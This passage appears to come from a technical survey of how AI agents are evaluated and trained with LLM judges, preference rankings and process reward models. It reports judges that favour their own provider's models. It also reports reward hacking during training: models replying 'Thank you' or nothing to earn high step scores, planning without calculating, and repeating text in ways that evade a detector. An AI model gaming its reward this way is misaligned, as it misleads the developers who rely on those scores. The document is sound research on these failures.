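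Huang and colleagues confirmed that the gap between the top models matters. When they removed the second-placed model from the Chatbot Arena data, changing the leader required deleting 38 votes instead of two. Without the second- to fifth-placed models, it required deleting 63. That is still only 0.1 percent of the votes, but they are the most damaging ones, and ordinary sampling would almost never remove them all together. Deleting ten times as many votes at random changed the leader in less than a quarter of trials, even with the nearly tied second-placed model still in the data.

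Huang and colleagues attribute the greater stability of MT-bench to its expert judges and its 80 carefully designed questions. But MT-bench also had only six models, which makes a wide gap between the top models more likely, so the comparison doesn't show how much the experts contributed. Human votes were not consistently more or less fragile than those of LLM judges. In a ranking of basketball teams, removing 17 of 109,892 games changed the top team.

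Reporting uncertainty reduces the problem but does not remove it. Chatbot Arena also publishes ranks in which a model shares first place unless another model's confidence interval lies entirely above its own. Under this rule, changing the set of models in first place took 29 deletions instead of two. Such a rule replaces near-ties between scores with near-ties between the ends of intervals.

A ranking that survives the removal of many votes can still be wrong. If the biased chain of eleven versions were built from a very large number of comparisons, the false gap of 87 Elo would remain even after many of them were deleted. Testing for bias requires a different judge or a known right answer.

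### Changing the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, tested how changing the LLM judge affects a ranking. They took 4,000 comparisons of nine systems from Chatbot Arena, each with a human user's vote, and had five LLM judges repeat every comparison in both presentation orders. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis.

They had predicted that the judges would often disagree with individual votes but still produce similar rankings. The second part of the prediction required a median rank correlation with the human ranking above 0.8, where 1 means the same order for every pair. The median was 0.67. For each correlation, the table gives the number of system pairs, out of 36, that the judge and the human votes put in the same order. The last column covers only the 23 pairs for which the human votes showed a statistically clear winner.

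| Judge | Rank correlation | Pairs in the human order | Judge's clear winners that matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.89 | 34 of 36 | 22 of 23 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 | 15 of 17 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.67 | 30 of 36 | 17 of 19 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.17 | 21 of 36 | 7 of 14 |

Some of the disagreement is noise. If the nine systems were about equally strong, 4,000 votes would leave a standard error of about 16 Elo on each gap in the human ranking, enough to swap systems with similar ratings. Han and Kim found that purely random disagreements could have produced each of the five correlations, so the correlations alone don't show that the judges were biased.

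The Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite judges all favoured systems from their own provider more than the human voters did, while Haiku favoured its own provider's systems less than the voters did. Luna favoured Anthropic's systems, although OpenAI developed it. Human votes put Claude Opus 4 seventh of the nine systems, whereas the Opus and Sonnet judges put it fourth.

More verdicts did not resolve most of these disagreements. On 22 of the 23 pairs, Haiku and Flash-Lite reliably reached the human conclusion with 25 verdicts, fewer than the number of human votes needed on eight pairs. Sonnet, Opus and Luna failed to reach it reliably on 6, 8 and 16 pairs respectively, even with up to 100 verdicts. Bias would produce this pattern, although on some pairs the judge's preference may have been too close to even for a reliable result.

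Developers without human votes often check a judge's conclusion with a second judge from another provider. Han and Kim found that this helped when one judge was poor. Luna alone was right on half of the pairs where it found a clear winner. When Luna and Haiku reached the same conclusion, they were right on seven of eight pairs, but requiring them to agree left the other 15 of the 23 pairs without a conclusion. Requiring Haiku and Flash-Lite to agree did not help, because each made only one mistake and it was the same one.

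These results have several limitations. Han and Kim planned to use six judges but dropped one after seeing the results of the three Anthropic judges, citing logistical reasons. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain its poor results. Without Luna, the median correlation is 0.78, still just below the threshold. The votes also record what users liked, which may differ from what was correct. The larger Anthropic judges agreed with users less than Haiku did, but they may have given more weight to correctness.

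### When rankings survive a biased judge

Remeli and Hardt (2026), in *Correct Looks Better*, avoided relying on unreliable votes by using five benchmarks with known answers, covering subjects such as mathematics and general knowledge. On each benchmark, they ranked 10 to 27 models by accuracy. They then had an LLM judge compare pairs of answers without seeing the correct answer, and fitted a Bradley-Terry ranking to its choices.

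Almost 60 percent of the comparisons were between two right answers or two wrong ones, where correctness could not determine the winner. The judge's rankings still tracked accuracy closely, with only 6 to 9 percent of model pairs in the wrong order on four benchmarks. Remeli and Hardt extended the Bradley-Terry model to correct for answer length, formatting and the judge's preference for models from its own family. These corrections changed the rankings little.

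For example, suppose X answers 70 percent of questions correctly and Y answers 60 percent, independently of each other. Both are right or both are wrong on 54 percent of questions, X alone is right on 28 percent, and Y alone is right on 18 percent. If the judge picks the right answer 90 percent of the time when only one is right, and otherwise chooses at random, X wins 54 percent of comparisons. The random choices narrow X's lead but don't reverse it. Y would rank first only if the judge preferred Y's style in more than 57 percent of the comparisons where both are right or both are wrong.

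If X's accuracy is only 62 percent, a style preference of 52 percent is enough to put Y first. Biases therefore cause reversals mostly between models that are close together. Remeli and Hardt kept only models whose accuracy differed by at least one percentage point, although they report that this filter had little effect on their results. Their models also ranged from very small ones to leading commercial systems. Han and Kim compared nine popular systems on open-ended requests, which may have no single right answer. These differences could explain why one study found stable rankings and the other didn't.

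Comparisons were especially useful when the judge was weak. On SimpleQA, a test of factual knowledge, one judge could answer only 4.9 percent of the questions itself. Its comparisons put 20 percent of model pairs in the wrong order. When Remeli and Hardt instead had it mark each answer as correct or incorrect, the resulting ranking put 38 percent in the wrong order. Comparisons did better than marking for three of the four weak judges tested. With the strongest judge, marking was slightly better on average.

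A ranking based only on comparisons where both answers were correct or both were incorrect still put 84 percent of pairs of models in the right order. One reason was what Remeli and Hardt call echo, in which a model keeps repeating text after its final answer. Less accurate models did this more often, and it made the judge less likely to choose their answers in these comparisons. When Remeli and Hardt added echo to the first of two correct or two incorrect answers, the judge's probability of choosing it fell from 65 to 29 percent. When only one answer was correct, adding echo had no clear effect.

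The judge's bias against echo improved the ranking only because weaker models produced more of it. Echo doesn't make an answer wrong, so if a developer trained a weak model to stop after its final answer, the model would win more comparisons without becoming more accurate. Remeli and Hardt did not test models optimised to win comparisons.

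## From scores for steps to a verdict on a whole solution

Comparisons can also score the parts of a single solution. A developer then has to combine those scores into a score for the whole solution, which may be much longer than anything the overseer compared.

### Rewards learned from short clips

Christiano and colleagues learned the reward of each step from comparisons of short video clips. They then trained the agent to maximise the sum of these rewards over an episode, meaning one complete attempt at the task. Yang and colleagues give this sum, with an optional discount on later steps, as the general training objective for reasoning models.

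The Bradley-Terry formula depends only on the difference between two scores. If two clips both have 25 steps, adding a constant c to the reward of every step raises both scores by 25c and leaves the difference unchanged. Such comparisons therefore can't determine c, however many are collected, and its value may depend on arbitrary factors such as the network's starting weights.

The constant matters when episodes differ in length. With c = 0.05, a 100-step episode gains 5 points and a 40-step episode gains 2. If the two are equally good, that difference of 3 log-odds makes the learned reward favour the longer one at odds of about 20 to 1. An agent that maximises this reward has an incentive to prolong its episodes. If c is -0.05, it has an incentive to finish early, even by giving up.

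Discounting weakens this effect but doesn't remove it. If each step counts 1 percent less than the one before, the longer episode still leads by 1.5 log-odds, or odds of 4.5 to 1. The developer could also set the average reward per step to zero by convention, but an agent whose steps are all slightly better than average would still gain by taking more of them.

Comparing episodes of different lengths does determine c, because the 60 extra steps contribute 60c to the difference. But it also adds the overseer's bias about length to the reward. Suppose the overseer favors the longer of two equally good episodes by 0.3 log-odds, choosing it 57 percent of the time. The fitted c is then 0.005 per step, which again adds up to 3 log-odds over 600 extra steps.

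Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, avoids the problem by training the reward model to predict the final score at every point in a response. Each step's credit is the change in this prediction. The changes add up to the final prediction minus the first, however many steps there are, so any constant added to every prediction cancels.

An ordinary reward model can't be used this way, because its training affects only the score at the end. When Nikulkov gave seven such models only the first halves of pairs of responses, they picked the better response 48 to 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 to 94 percent with complete responses. The new training raised the largest model's accuracy on half-responses from 60 to 89 percent.

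### What a label means after an error

When step 12 of the billing task uses the wrong currency unit, a later step that handles the stored price correctly can count as either wrong or sound. A developer who wants step labels has to choose a convention for such cases.

One option is to stop labelling at the first error. Lightman and colleagues had people mark the steps of a mathematical solution as positive, negative or neutral, up to and including the first incorrect step. This kept the labelling quick. It also made the comparison with outcome supervision fairer, because for a wrong solution the step labels added only the location of the first mistake. Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VersaPRM*, used a language model to label about 84,000 solutions in fields from law to biology, and discarded every step after the first bad one. The training data for such a model has no examples of steps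 after an error, so training doesn't determine how the model will score them.

These labels also contain errors. When Zeng and colleagues checked a sample by hand, they agreed with the language model on 83 percent of the solutions it had passed and 70 percent of those it had faulted. They estimate that about 75 percent of their solutions have correct labels, compared with about 80 percent of the solutions that people labelled for Lightman and colleagues.

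A stricter convention counts a step as wrong if it depends on an earlier mistake. In *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) had mathematicians apply this convention to 1,860 steps in 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout. This convention can count one mistake many times, as can the fixed answer key in the tool-call tests of Noorain and colleagues.

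*The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) labels prefixes instead of steps. A prefix is the solution from its beginning up to some step, and it is faulty if it contains an error anywhere. This avoids deciding whether a step that builds on an error is correct. The labels can change only once, from sound to faulty, and the whole solution is faulty exactly when its last prefix is.

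The drawback is that a faulty prefix can never become sound again, even if the agent notices its mistake at step 12 and fixes it at step 15. Jia, Fang and colleagues limit their main analysis to solutions without self-correction, but say their method can be adjusted to handle solutions with it.

### Five rules for combining step scores

Once every step has a score, the developer needs one number for the whole solution. Zeng and colleagues define three rules, which take the average score, the lowest score or the score of the last step. Lightman and colleagues use the product of the step scores, and standard reinforcement learning uses their sum. The table shows all five rules applied to three solutions.

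| Rule | Ten steps at 0.95 | Nine steps at 0.99, one at 0.3 | Forty steps at 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.99, or 0.30 if the weak step is last | 0.95 |
| Sum | 9.5 | 9.2 | 38 |

If the score of 0.3 marks a real error, the ten steady steps should rank above the solution that contains it. The average, the product and the minimum all give that ranking, but the margin under the average is small and disappears in longer solutions. A solution with 99 steps at 0.99 and one at 0.3 averages 0.98, which is higher than the average for ten steps at 0.95.

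Multiplying the step scores ranks a solution with forty steps at 0.95 below the solution with the probable error. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the scores mean. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to estimate the chance that a step goes wrong given that every earlier step was right. Multiplying the chances of not going wrong gives the probability that the whole solution is right, by the chain rule of probability, even if errors are correlated. If each 0.95 is an accurate estimate of the chance that a step is right given that the earlier ones were, the forty-step solution has only a 13 percent chance of being right and should rank lower.

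But suppose the model scores steps too low, giving 0.95 to steps that are right 99.5 percent of the time. The forty-step solution then has an 82 percent chance of being right, about six times the product of its scores. Zhang, Shan and colleagues use the logarithm of each probability as the step's reward, which turns the product into a sum. The logarithm of 0.95 is about -0.05, so a score of 0.95 on every sound step has the same effect as the constant c = -0.05 and penalises long solutions.

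The product is also wrong when the model scores each step without assuming that the earlier ones were right. Suppose twenty steps of the billing task rely on one reading of the exchange-rate requirement, which has a 95 percent chance of being correct, and nothing else can fail. Scoring each step at 0.95 gives a product of 0.36, although the chance that all twenty are right is 0.95. Conditional scores would be 0.95 for the first of these steps and 1 for the rest.

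For the same reason, a developer can't multiply scores for prefixes. Suppose a model detects an error at step 3 of ten. If it scores steps separately, it might give 0.2 to step 3 and 0.95 to the others. The product is 0.13, but the last score is 0.95, which doesn't reflect the error. If the model scores prefixes, it might give 0.95 twice and then 0.2 from step 3 onwards. The last score is a sensible verdict, but the product is about 0.000002 because the same error lowers eight of the scores.

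Like the rule that every step must pass, the minimum becomes stricter on longer solutions, because one mistakenly low score for a sound step is enough to lower it, and more steps give more chances for such a mistake.

The sum has the opposite problem, because every step with a positive score raises it, even if the step is padding. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that a very small model rewarded only for its steps often contradicted itself, and suggests that its longer solutions may be the cause.

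The sum is nevertheless easier to learn from. Emadi considers an agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right in a 100-step task. A small improvement in per-step accuracy raises the chance of a fully correct trajectory by only 0.006 times as much as it raises the expected number of correct steps, so an agent trained on the product would get almost no signal at first. Emadi suggests starting with the sum and shifting towards the product as the agent improves.

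The choice of rule also affects how a process reward model learns when the developer knows only whether each final answer was right. Training then adjusts the step scores until their combination matches whether each answer was right. The average assigns equal blame to every step in a wrong solution, but Jia, Fang and colleagues wanted to assign most of it to the most suspicious prefix. When they used only the highest error probability in each solution, the model learned to give meaningful scores only to the last prefix, which is enough to decide whether the solution is wrong. They therefore use a weighted average that gives suspicious prefixes more weight but still counts the others.

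### Finding the first error

*Let's Verify Step by Step* provided the best-known early evidence for process supervision. For each of 500 competition mathematics problems, Lightman and colleagues generated up to 1,860 solutions with a version of GPT-4 and chose the one with the highest product of step scores. The chosen solution had the right answer 78.2 percent of the time, more often than when they chose with an outcome-trained model or by majority vote, and the lead grew with the number of solutions. On 234 questions from newer science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions each, choosing with the process-trained model gave the right answer 72.9 percent of the time, compared with 63.8 percent for the outcome-trained model and 61.3 percent for majority vote.

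The two reward models had different training data, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller models on identical solutions labeled by the large process reward model. Process supervision again outperformed outcome supervision. An earlier study by Uesato and others had found little difference between the two on grade-school problems.

These results from 2023 show how often a reward model chose a solution with the right answer, but not whether it could find a mistake. ProcessBench, a benchmark from 2024, tests this by asking for the first wrong step in a solution or a statement that there is none. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* describes the score as the harmonic mean of the share of flawed solutions in which the model identifies the exact step and the share of sound solutions it passes. A model that passes every solution therefore scores 0, because it finds none of the mistakes.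 A process reward model's answer is usually the first step it scores below a threshold, such as the 0.5 in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

The table compares scores on ProcessBench with scores on the same task in Hard2Verify, which has harder problems and solutions from stronger models. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues (2026) report most of the ProcessBench scores in *GPRM*, and they also developed the model of that name. The Hard2Verify scores come from Pandit and colleagues.

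| Model | Kind | ProcessBench | Hard2Verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General reasoning model | 87.9 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Process reward model | 78.3 | 37.3 |
| GPRM-14B | Process reward model | 75.8 | not tested |
| Qwen2.5-72B | General model | 61.2 | 16.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | General model | 58.0 | 2.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Process reward model | 42.1 | 8.4 |
| GPT-5 | General reasoning model | not tested | 69.7 |
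| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General reasoning model | not tested | 52.5 |

GPRM, published in November 2026, does well for its size but is behind o1-mini, a general model from 2024. The Hard2Verify results date from October 2025, so they include none of the 2026 frontier models, which would probably do better. But they show that a good score on ProcessBench may not carry over to harder work, since Qwen's large process reward model scored less than half as high on Hard2Verify as on ProcessBench.

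Pandit and colleagues attribute the low scores to weaker models marking nearly every step as correct. The averages they report for Llama imply that it accepted about 98 percent of the error-free solutions and found the first error in about 1 percent of the flawed ones.

In *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found the same leniency on PRMBench, another benchmark for step scores. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model accepted 95 percent of correct steps but caught only 31 percent of wrong ones. They attribute the leniency partly to the training data. In the dataset that Lightman and colleagues released, 73 percent of steps are correct but only 14 percent of solutions are, because one wrong step makes the whole solution wrong.

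With these error rates, passing every step is weak evidence that a solution is sound. If errors are independent, a sound ten-step solution passes 62 percent of the time, and one with a single flaw passes 45 percent of the time. The sound solution is only 1.4 times as likely to pass as the flawed one, compared with 9.9 times for the overseer in the earlier example who caught 90 percent of flaws.

Some process reward models are strict rather than lenient. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), a model for medical reasoning caught 84 percent of the wrong steps but often marked correct steps as wrong.

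Agrawal and colleagues reduced the leniency by training on comparisons between a correct and an incorrect next step for the same prefix. Some incorrect steps are true statements from later in the same solution, which are wrong at that point because the solution hasn't yet justified them. On PRMBench, the share of wrong steps that the model accepted fell from 69 to 47 percent.

However, this kind of training brings back the undetermined constant. Both steps in a pair follow the same prefix, so raising all scores after one prefix by 2 and lowering all scores after another by 1 would not affect the training formula. The comparisons can show which next step is better, but they don't by themselves make scores at different points in a solution comparable. A developer who wants to add the scores or apply one threshold to all of them needs another way to put them on a common scale.

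### High scores after a fatal step

A process reward model may find the first error and then give high scores to the steps that depend on it. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues measured how often this happens when the model doesn't receive its earlier verdicts. In 45 percent of cases, it found the first error but then "broke the chain", apparently by accepting later steps that relied on the error. It missed the error in another 30 percent. When the model received its earlier verdicts, the share of broken chains fell to 36 percent.

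How much a broken chain matters depends on how the step scores are combined. The minimum still reflects the low score at the error, but the last-step score doesn't, and every high score after the error weakens the low score's effect on the average.

Such a recovery is reasonable for a list with one wrong entry, which is still mostly right, but not for a proof. Nikulkov tested a model on a list of the first ten Fibonacci numbers with one entry wrong. The running score dropped sharply at the wrong number, then partly recovered over the correct numbers that followed.

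A model can also mark an error too early. When Zhang, Jiao and colleagues tested a model without showing it the later steps, it located the first error in 49 percent of cases, chose the wrong step in 38 percent and missed the error in 13 percent. When it could see the later steps, it chose the wrong step in 16 percent. They explain that some steps look like mistakes but are detours that the solution later uses.

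GPRM uses both kinds of information. Removing them in turn from its smaller version gave these scores:

| Information available to the model | ProcessBench | PRMBench |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier verdicts and later steps | 72.3 | 72.9 |
| Later steps only | 61.1 | 69.8 |
| Earlier verdicts only | 56.3 | 71.6 |
| Neither | 57.0 | 66.2 |

On ProcessBench, the earlier verdicts helped only when combined with the later steps. On PRMBench, where the task is to find every wrong step, not just the first, they also helped on their own. Passing verdicts forward is also risky because a wrong verdict on step 3 becomes part of the evidence for step 4.

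Using later steps to judge an earlier one adds little computation when the solution is already complete. In tests by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, it increased the amount of text the model processed by about 10 percent. It adds more when the scores guide the solution as it is being written, because the system has to complete every candidate before it can judge the next step. This increased the text processed by 72 percent. An agent that sends payments or deletes files may not be able to complete a candidate just to judge one of its steps.

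### Is feedback on the result enough?

Step labels are expensive, so it matters whether a developer could learn the same things from final results alone. Two theoretical papers seem to give opposite answers.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, consider a learner who has n recorded trajectories of H steps and knows only the total reward of each. The learner finds the step rewards whose sums best match the totals, and then uses them as if an overseer had supplied them. When the learner uses these rewards to predict how well a new policy (a way of choosing actions) will do, the error is, with high probability, at most a constant times

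H^(3/2) × √(C log(|R|/δ)/n)

Here |R| is the number of reward functions the learner considers, and δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. C measures coverage, or how well the recorded data represent what the new policy would do. For each pair of situation and action, we divide the new policy's probability of reaching it by the old policy's, and C is the largest of these ratios.

To keep the error fixed, n must grow in proportion to H³ × C. If C stays the same, doubling the horizon takes eight times as much data. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie conclude that if process supervision works better in practice, the reason is probably the training methods rather than a lack of information in the results. They extend the theorem to Bradley-Terry comparisons between whole trajectories. All their trajectories have the same number of steps, so the undetermined constant doesn't matter.

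Emadi asks how many final results it takes to tell whether step t was sound. Every later step blurs the difference between a good and a bad step t, and at most a fraction η of the difference survives each one. If Δ² is the size of the difference right after step t, on a standard statistical measure, a test with total error ε needs at least

(1 - ε)²/(η^(H - t) × Δ²)

results. This number grows exponentially with the distance from step t to the end. With η = 0.9, Δ² = 0.1 and a million results, a test can reach back about 110 steps. Ten times as many results would add only 22 steps. With η = 0.7, a million results reach back 32 steps.

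Emadi identifies coverage as the assumption that separates the two papers. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie treat C as bounded, whereas in Emadi's setting it grows exponentially with the horizon. For example, suppose the data come from an agent that gets 95 percent of its steps right and can't repair mistakes, and the developer wants to evaluate a policy that makes none. The old agent finishes without a mistake in only 0.6 percent of 100-step runs, while the new policy always does, so C is at least 169. At 200 steps it is at least 28,500. Doubling the horizon therefore multiplies the data requirement by about 1,350, instead of by eight as it would if C stayed constant.

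Language models are especially prone to poor coverage, because the situation at each step includes all the text so far. If a new policy is 10 percent more likely than the old one to write each step of a particular 100-step solution, it is almost 14,000 times as likely to write the whole solution. For a robot whose situation is just its position in a room, many paths lead to the same position, so C can stay small even over a long horizon.

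Another difference is that Emadi's bound applies to tests based only on final results, while the learner of Jia, Rakhlin and Xie also uses the content of the steps. If the same mistake occurs early in some runs and late in others, a learner that recognises it can apply what it learns from the late cases to the early ones, which Emadi's bound doesn't rule out.

A faint signal can be harmless. If later steps repair most early errors, the developer can learn little about step 3 from the results, but step 3 also has little effect on them. The problem is serious when errors are permanent and frequent. An error at step 3 can then ruin the whole run, but almost every run fails anyway, so the developer learns little about step 3 from one more failure.

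A developer who can restart the agent from any point can estimate its chance of success before and after each step by running repeated attempts. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie prove that the change in this chance is an ideal step reward, whereas rewarding the chance itself can lead to a worse policy. If each step earns the current chance, an agent whose chance stays at 90 percent collects 36 points over forty steps but only 9 over ten. If each step earns the change, it collects nothing at either length.

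The billing agent's success rate gives a rough idea of which theory applies. If the agent already completes a third of its 100-step runs without a lasting error, C is about 3 for an otherwise identical agent that makes no mistakes, and feedback on results could be enough to improve the billing agent. If only one run in 30,000 succeeds, the developer will probably need step labels.

The experiments are consistent with this, though they don't test it directly. Pandit and colleagues note that using step scores as training rewards has brought only limited gains over rewarding the final answer, which is what Jia, Rakhlin and Xie would predict when coverage is good. Step labels still help with locating errors, which is a different task. The best model that Nikulkov trained on final answers alone scored 44.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 78.3 for Qwen's process reward model, although Qwen's model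 is nine times larger.

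## What selection and training do to judging errors

If the errors in step scores average to zero, the scores give a fair estimate of an agent's average quality. But they can mislead a developer who uses them to pick one solution or train the agent, because the highest scores tend to go to work the overseer overrated.

### The best of 100 trajectories

Suppose the billing agent attempts the task 100 times, and the overseer rates all 100 steps of each attempt with a random error of 1 point per step. As before, the error in each attempt's total score has a standard deviation of 10 points. Suppose the attempts' true quality also has a standard deviation of 10 points, and that both the error and the true quality follow a bell curve.

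The attempt with the highest total will score about 35 points above the average, or 3.5 standard deviations of the noise. Since quality and noise vary equally, half of that lead comes from quality and half from noise. The winner's score therefore overstates its quality by about 18 points, even though the overseer has no bias.

Picking the winner is still worthwhile, because the noisy ratings capture 71 percent of the 25 points that perfect ratings would have gained. If quality and rating errors are normally distributed, this share equals the correlation between score and quality. A second rating of the winner, with fresh random errors, would be right on average except for any bias that the two ratings share.

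More candidates also help under these assumptions. With 1,000 attempts, the winner is 23 points better than average. But suppose one attempt in 1,000 contains a phrase that makes the overseer add 100 points, and that such attempts are otherwise ordinary. The phrase raises the average score by only a tenth of a point, so it would hardly affect a measurement of that average. Yet an attempt that contains it almost always wins, and a larger pool is more likely to include one. The winner's real lead over the average attempt therefore averages 11 points with 10 candidates, 16 with 100, and only 10 with 1,000.

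Pass-or-fail verdicts have a similar problem when sound work is rare. The overseer in the earlier example passes a sound 100-step trajectory 9.9 times as often as one with a single flaw. If half the attempts are sound and the rest have one flaw, 91 percent of accepted work is sound. If the task is so hard that only 1 percent of attempts are sound, that share falls to 9 percent.

### Choosing among answers to one prompt

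Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted scores across a whole dataset. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested whether that correlation predicts how well the judge picks the best answer to a prompt. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts on a scale of 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores supplied with the data.

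The overall correlation between GPT-5's scores and the reference scores was 0.47, but choosing GPT-5's favourite captured only 21 percent of the possible gain over a random choice. GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 32 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance. Differences between prompts accounted for 74 percent of the variation in GPT-5's scores and 81 percent in the reference scores. Much of the correlation therefore came from agreement about which prompts get good answers, which doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Within prompts, the correlation was 0.27, from which the bell-curve rule predicts a gain of 27 percent, fairly close to the 21 percent that Landesberg found.

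Ties probably account for some of the remaining difference. GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of pairs. When it compared 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 60 to 4 percent, and the share of the possible gain it achieved rose from 21 to 61 percent. These figures are for choosing between two answers, and 500 of the pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easier. In stricter tests with four answers, direct comparison did not always help.

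### Training on step scores

Reinforcement learning applies selection thousands of times. The agent produces several solutions, an algorithm gives each step credit based on the judge's scores, and training makes steps with high credit more likely. If the judge mistakenly scores one kind of step too high, training makes that kind of step more common.

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) studied how the rule for combining step scores affects this process. They trained a process reward model on the human step labels released by Lightman and colleagues, then used it to train small Qwen models on about 8,000 math problems. Under the standard rule, a step's credit is the sum of its own score and all later scores. The table shows one solution from the paper, which begins with three "thinking" steps that restate the problem and plan the work. Its first mistake is in step 5.

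| Step | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under the softened minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (thinking) | 0.97 | 2.54 | -0.14 |
| 2 (thinking) | 0.75 | 1.57 | -0.19 |
| 3 (thinking) | 0.99 | 0.82 | -0.23 |
| 4 | 0.90 | -0.17 | -0.27 |
| 5 | -0.53 | -1.07 | -0.32 |
| 6 | 0.70 | -0.54 | -0.21 |
| 7 | -0.70 | -1.24 | -0.25 |
| 8 | -0.22 | -0.54 | -0.08 |
| 9 | -0.32 | -0.32 | -0.05 |

Although the solution is wrong, summing the step scores gives its thinking steps strongly positive credit and gives every step that tries to solve the problem negative credit. The individual scores are reasonable, since the plan was fine and only the calculation was wrong. But a model trained on these credits learned to plan and never calculate.

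Cheng and colleagues instead trained the model to raise the lowest score in each solution. Under a strict minimum, every step up to the worst one gets the worst step's score as its credit, here -0.70, and later steps get zero. In practice they used a softened version, which weights lower scores more heavily. Good planning can no longer make up for a bad calculation. Credit also stays within the range of a single step's score, so the model can't get more credit by adding steps.

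With the sum, training collapsed by step 25 (each step is one update of the model). By step 80, the model's average score on five mathematics benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. With the minimum, the average reached 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 of a model trained only on whether its final answers were right.

The minimum only delayed the problem. At about step 270, the step scores kept rising while the share of correct answers fell sharply. The model had learned to reply with "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing at all. The process reward model gave these replies high scores because it reads from left to right, so the scores could not reflect that no solution followed. This reward hacking, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better, occurred in every run that used step scores alone. Checking the final answers to a tenth of the problems prevented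 it in the main experiment and raised the benchmark average to 53.3.

A separate run, in which Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores, collapsed even with those checks. It was stable until training step 360. At step 361, some long and highly repetitive solutions appeared among those that the answer checker marked correct, and by step 365, rewards and accuracy had dropped sharply. The checker did not penalize the repetition because it evaluated only the answer, and the process reward model did not because its training data contained no such text. When the researchers stopped rewarding solutions that a repetition detector flagged, the model being trained learned to repeat itself in ways the detector missed.

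### Using step scores only when answers give no signal

Taking the minimum still reduces all the step scores to one number. Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026) argue in *VeriGate* that one biased step score can then distort the reward for the whole solution, and that the single number doesn't show which steps deserve credit. They also found that a strong process reward model's scores matched correctness fairly well on an easier benchmark but much less well on harder ones, where many correct solutions got low scores. Developers most need step scores on hard problems, where right answers are rare.

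VeriGate therefore relies on the answer checker whenever it can. The model attempts each problem several times. If some attempts are right and others wrong, training uses only the final answers. If all are wrong, the final answers don't distinguish the attempts, so training uses the step scores. Hard problems often produce only wrong answers. If a model has a 5 percent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, eight attempts will all fail 66 percent of the time.

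Each step's credit is then the sum of its own score and all later scores, as in the rule that collapsed for Cheng and colleagues. VeriGate subtracts the average credit over all attempts at the problem from each credit and divides by the standard deviation. The table shows the percentage of problems that a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters solved on three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training signal | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC |
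|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 71.1 | 39.8 | 15.1 |
| Product of step scores | 31.2 | 14.2 | 3.6 |
| VeriGate's credits on every problem | 67.7 | 34.0 | 7.2 |
| Answers first, then product | 71.0 | 39.6 | 25.3 |
| Answers first, then VeriGate's credits | 72.1 | 41.6 | 27.7 |

When training used the step scores on every problem, the product did much worse than VeriGate's credits. Giving priority to final answers improved both and left them within 3 points of each other on each benchmark. Training on the product alone did little harm to a 7-billion-parameter model, which scored 61.0 percent on MATH-500, compared with 61.7 percent when trained on final answers only. The risk therefore also depends on the model.

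Scores from a second process reward model showed that much of the improvement in step scores was false. The model trained on the product averaged 0.51 from the process reward model used in training but 0.03 from the second one. The VeriGate model averaged 0.20 from the first and 0.14 from the second. Both models gave right answers less than 2 percent of the time in this test.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang prove that adding the same amount to every credit for a problem doesn't affect training. Adding the same amount to every step score does, because each credit is the sum of the remaining step scores and so increases more in longer attempts. Subtracting an average therefore doesn't remove the undetermined constant in the step scores.

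### Selection repeated over generations

Selection can also continue from one model to the next when the outputs that people or judges prefer become training data for a successor. Suppose a judge compares outputs two at a time and has a bias towards confident prose of 0.05 log-odds, the same size as the overseer's bias in the chain of eleven versions. If half the outputs are confident at first and each new model copies the winners, 56 percent are confident after 10 generations and 92 percent after 100. Almost all outputs eventually become confident, even though the bias is too small to notice in any one generation.

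Falahati, Amiri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Game*, analyse a general version of this process with two selectors, the model's owner and the public. Each has a fixed reward function r, which gives every possible output x a score. In each generation:

1. The owner draws a pool of outputs from the current model and selects from it, choosing each x with a probability proportional to exp(r(x)). For a pool of two, this is the Bradley-Terry formula.
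2. The next model trains on the selected outputs.
3. The public selects from the new model's outputs by the same formula, using its own rewards, and its choices join the data for later generations.

The long-run result depends on which outputs each side likes best:

- **Same favourites:** The share of all other outputs shrinks exponentially towards zero. If there is a single favourite, the model ends up producing nothing else.
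- **Overlapping favourites:** Only outputs that are favourites of both sides survive.
- **No shared favourites:** Only the owner's favourites survive, and among them those the public likes best.

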